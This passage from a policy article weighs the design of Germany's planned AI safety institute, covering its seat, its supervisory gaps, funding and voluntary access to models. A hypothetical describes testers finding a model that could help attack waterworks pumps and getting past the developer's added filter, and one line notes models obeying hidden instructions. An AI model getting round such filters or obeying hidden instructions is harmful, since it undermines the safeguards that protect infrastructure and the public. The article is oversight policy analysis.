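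Berlin is the institute's seat for the first phase only. Saarland offered to help with the rent if the institute came to Saarbrücken, where it would have been near CISPA, DFKI and two Max Planck institutes. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of the Bundestag campaigned for Dresden and Darmstadt. Saarland's economics minister has said the state will try again in the second phase.

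Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin for both phases because the institute will have to brief ministries at short notice and may handle classified material. Germany moved the headquarters of its foreign intelligence service from Bavaria to Berlin for similar reasons. This is a good argument for an institute that mainly advises, but a weaker one if it mainly does research, because researchers tend to go where other researchers are.

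### What each authority can do

The KI-MIG, the German law that implements the AI Act, gives the Bundesnetzagentur most of the new work. The agency supervises AI in radio equipment and in several sensitive areas, including education, critical infrastructure and worker management. In its own areas, it also enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules. It receives complaints about any breach of the Act and passes them on if another authority is responsible. A new coordination and competence centre at the agency helps the other supervisors with difficult cases, and the federal states can hand their own AI supervision over to the agency.

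All this concerns AI systems in use, while the AI Office in Brussels supervises the general-purpose models behind them. The German government said in 2025 that it planned no national rules for models. The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission but doesn't need a licence.

| Body | Main task | Power over a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| DE-AISI | Studies advanced models and advises the federal government | None |
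| BSI | Cybersecurity, and the security side of DE-AISI | Can warn users, but can't stop a release |
| Bundesnetzagentur | Supervises many uses of AI, and covers the safety side of DE-AISI | Can ask the Commission to act if its own supervision requires it |
| BaFin and other sector supervisors | AI in finance, the media and certain products | None over the model itself |
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models | Can demand documents and access, require changes and impose fines |

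In 2025 the government said the BSI needed new powers to monitor the cybersecurity of AI systems, and said it was considering a change to the law on the BSI.

### Where a dangerous finding could get stuck

Suppose an American developer lets DE-AISI test a new model two weeks before its release. The testers find that an ordinary customer could use the model to take over the pumps of a waterworks. They have tried this only in a simulation, with a control system that is common in Germany and rare elsewhere. The developer's own tests didn't include that system.

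DE-AISI tells the developer what its testers found. The AI Act requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the developer is the first to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. It adds a filter for questions about pumps and keeps to its release date. The testers get round the filter in an afternoon and can tell the developer, but they can't make it delay the release.

The institute then informs the digital ministry and the National Security Council. A minister can call the company, but Germany has no rules for models that would let the minister stop the release. The BSI can warn the waterworks, which would help those that can quickly disconnect their pumps from the internet. A public warning would reach more of them but also reveal what the developer had shared in confidence, and the developer might then refuse to share its next model.

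The Bundesnetzagentur supervises AI in critical infrastructure, but this waterworks doesn't use any AI. The danger is that an outsider will use a chatbot to attack it. The agency can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model if this is necessary for the agency's own supervision, but such an attack doesn't obviously qualify.

The most useful thing DE-AISI could do is report the finding to the AI Office, which can order changes to the model. Wählisch points out that Germany hasn't yet settled when the institute must involve the AI Office, the BSI or the Bundesnetzagentur, or which authority can then demand a correction. If the finding reaches Brussels, officials have to decide whether a weakness that mostly affects one country is a systemic risk, because the Act defines such risks by their impact on the EU market. They may well decide that it is, since a model that can attack one control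 system can probably attack others.

If someone does attack the waterworks after the release, the developer must report a serious incident. This is the clearest reporting duty in the sequence, and it begins only after the harm has occurred.

Pralle and colleagues would keep some of these gaps. They suggest that DE-AISI might share only general findings with the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, and nothing about particular developers. Otherwise, they argue, companies will fear that whatever they show the institute voluntarily could lead to proceedings against them. This concern is reasonable, particularly while the two authorities with enforcement powers also form the core of the institute. But a general finding that "some models can attack control systems" would be of little use to anyone trying to get a particular model fixed.

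A rule that the institute publishes in advance could ease the conflict. DE-AISI could keep ordinary findings confidential but be required to tell the AI Office about any problem above a defined severity that the developer hasn't fixed by a set date. Researchers who find security flaws in ordinary software often give the manufacturer a similar deadline, and most manufacturers have come to accept this. Some AI developers might still refuse testing on these terms.

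### How narrow should the institute be?

Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, a 2026 position paper, describes a specialist laboratory for frontier models. It would focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Its staff would test models, study ways to make them safer and write regular reports for the ministries. It would not cover data protection, consumer protection, labour law or AI ethics, which Bitkom considers the job of other authorities. Bitkom also wants the institute to stay out of debates about data centres and competitiveness, so that politicians can't use it for other purposes.

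The KI Bundesverband is more interested in defence. In a letter in May, it asked for a task force of experts from companies, universities and security agencies to work out how to detect and repel attacks made with AI. It also wanted German and European AI systems for this purpose, which some of its more than 600 member companies would presumably want to supply. By the end of June, according to its *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), it was calling for a national institute, although the government had decided on one three weeks earlier. Bitkom, by contrast, says explicitly that the institute should spot dangers early and leave defence against them to others.

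The researchers' concept is much broader. Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski of DFKI developed it with Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic of CISPA, Johann Laux of Oxford and Markus Langer of Freiburg. According to Wählisch, the DFKI researchers also want the institute to deal with ethical questions, data privacy and human oversight, and with how AI is used at work, in health care, by the police and in public services. Baum wants "a roof with interfaces" rather than just another centre. It would connect AI developers, German industry, researchers, standards bodies and authorities such as the BSI.

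Bitkom's list is better suited to a small institute. Few people can test whether a model would help with a biological weapon, and they don't have time to assess hiring software as well. Germany already has supervisors for hiring software and data protection, while nobody in the federal government was clearly responsible for loss of control before DE-AISI. But a narrow institute needs good contacts with those supervisors, because the same experiment can matter to both. If DE-AISI finds that a model obeys hidden instructions more often in Turkish than in German, a bank's supervisor should hear about it. The researchers' idea of a roof seems most useful here, although it might also bring projects to DFKI and CISPA, where five of the seven authors work.

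Bitkom's focus on "frontier AI" could also exclude risky specialised models. Pralle and colleagues give the example of genome language models, which learn from genetic sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text, and which could perhaps help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models may not cover such a model because it can do only one kind of task. If DE-AISI also examines only the most capable general models, perhaps nobody will examine it. The institute could choose models by the harm they might do, but it would then need a way to limit the list, or it would end up responsible for almost everything.

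### A company owned by the state

KIRA, Bitkom, and Pralle and colleagues all favour a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government. Pralle and colleagues, like KIRA, would model it on the innovation agency SPRIND.

The main reason is pay. A 2023 law lets SPRIND make exceptions, for compelling reasons, to the usual ban on paying staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues cite a payroll company's estimate that pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45 percent since 2023, so an institute without such exceptions would probably lose most of its preferred candidates to AI companies.

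The second reason is that the law lets SPRIND carry over up to 30 percent of its annual federal funding into the next year. If DE-AISI had €75 million a year and the same rule, it could carry over up to €22.5 million. For example, it might set aside €10 million to test a model promised for November, only for the developer to postpone it until February. The institute could lose the money at the end of December under an ordinary annual budget, but SPRIND's rule would still allow it to do the tests.

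Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that a company would have these advantages only if the Bundestag passed exemptions, and that a public authority might be able to get similar ones. In July 2026 the government said it couldn't yet give any details about the legal form.

Bitkom suggests a budget of at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. The annual figure is close to the British budget of about €76 million, which supports more than 250 employees at roughly €300,000 each, including equipment. This would be a large step for Germany, where the federal government spent about €7.9 million on interdisciplinary projects on safe and responsible AI in 2024, down from €9.4 million in 2023. However, it also gives €50 million a year to five university AI centres, such as the one in Tübingen, that do some research of this kind.

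Bitkom would release the money in stages, only as the institute hires outstanding people. This would protect taxpayers from paying for an expensive institute with mediocre staff. But good candidates will ask how secure the budget is, and it would depend on whether people like them accept the job. Bitkom more helpfully suggests that the institute begin by hiring a technical director with an international reputation, who can then attract a team. The British institute recruited its first researchers within eleven weeks, and the prime minister at the time personally helped persuade them.

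### Independent of whom?

As a company, DE-AISI would be more clearly separate from the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, but not automatically independent of the government, which as sole owner would appoint the director and could give instructions. Pralle and colleagues see this as a strength because it keeps the institute democratically accountable. Wählisch is more worried about political influence. He points to the United States, where the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025 and shifted its mission toward national security and competitiveness. He recommends stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient results.

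These protections matter more than the legal form. For example, the articles of association could let the government choose which dangers the institute studies first but forbid it from dictating or suppressing test results.

The companies whose models DE-AISI will test also have views on its design. OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), an August entry in the lobby register, says the company supports a German institute and is contributing its experience from abroad. Bitkom's members include nearly all the large global technology companies. An institute that does research but can't give orders is convenient for these companies. It may still be the right design, and KIRA, which takes very little money from industry, wants much the same. But the government should probably be wary of developers' advice on when the institute may publish.

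### Is voluntary access enough?

Supporters of a purely scientific institute argue that it doesn't need legal powers because developers will cooperate anyway. According to Bitkom, the British institute's research is so good that companies show it unreleased models for their own benefit. The British institute's staff have published at the leading AI conferences and in *Science*, and it helps fund the Tübingen research on test awareness.

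The Mythos episode supports this argument up to a point. The British had no legal right to see the model, yet they saw it while nearly every other government had to wait. Their test results helped convince German lobbyists, and perhaps German ministers, that Germany needed an institute. A law that forces a company to hand over a model doesn't guarantee results like these, because the company can comply slowly and explain as little as possible.

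Germany can't count on getting models before their release as the British institute does. The British institute started in 2023, has a large staff and gets priority on public computers, while DE-AISI relies on the spare capacity of two authorities. Pralle and colleagues write that recent reports show early access can be difficult to get even in Britain. A company has less to gain from a second or third government running similar tests, unless that government can find something the others missed. German control systems and the German language would be sensible subjects to start with.

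Because access is voluntary, an institute that sharply criticises a developer may not get to test its next model, as Wählisch points out. The developer can also publicise that a government has tested its model without saying what the testers found or whether they thought its response to the findings was adequate. DE-AISI could partly address this by agreeing with each developer before testing that the institute will publish at least a short summary. But careless developers are the least likely to accept this condition or to ask for a test at all.

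The British experience suggests that voluntary access can be enough to learn what a cooperative company's model can do. But the British institute can't require a company to improve its safeguards or delay a release, so voluntary access isn't enough to get a dangerous model fixed.

Germany is in a better position than Britain in one respect, because the EU's AI Office can examine the most capable models without the developer's consent. DE-AISI could test what companies agree to show it and refer serious cases to the AI Office, provided that someone writes down when it must. It needs no permission to test models with downloadable weights. The BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur could test those now, and the results would give other developers some reason to take the new institute seriously.
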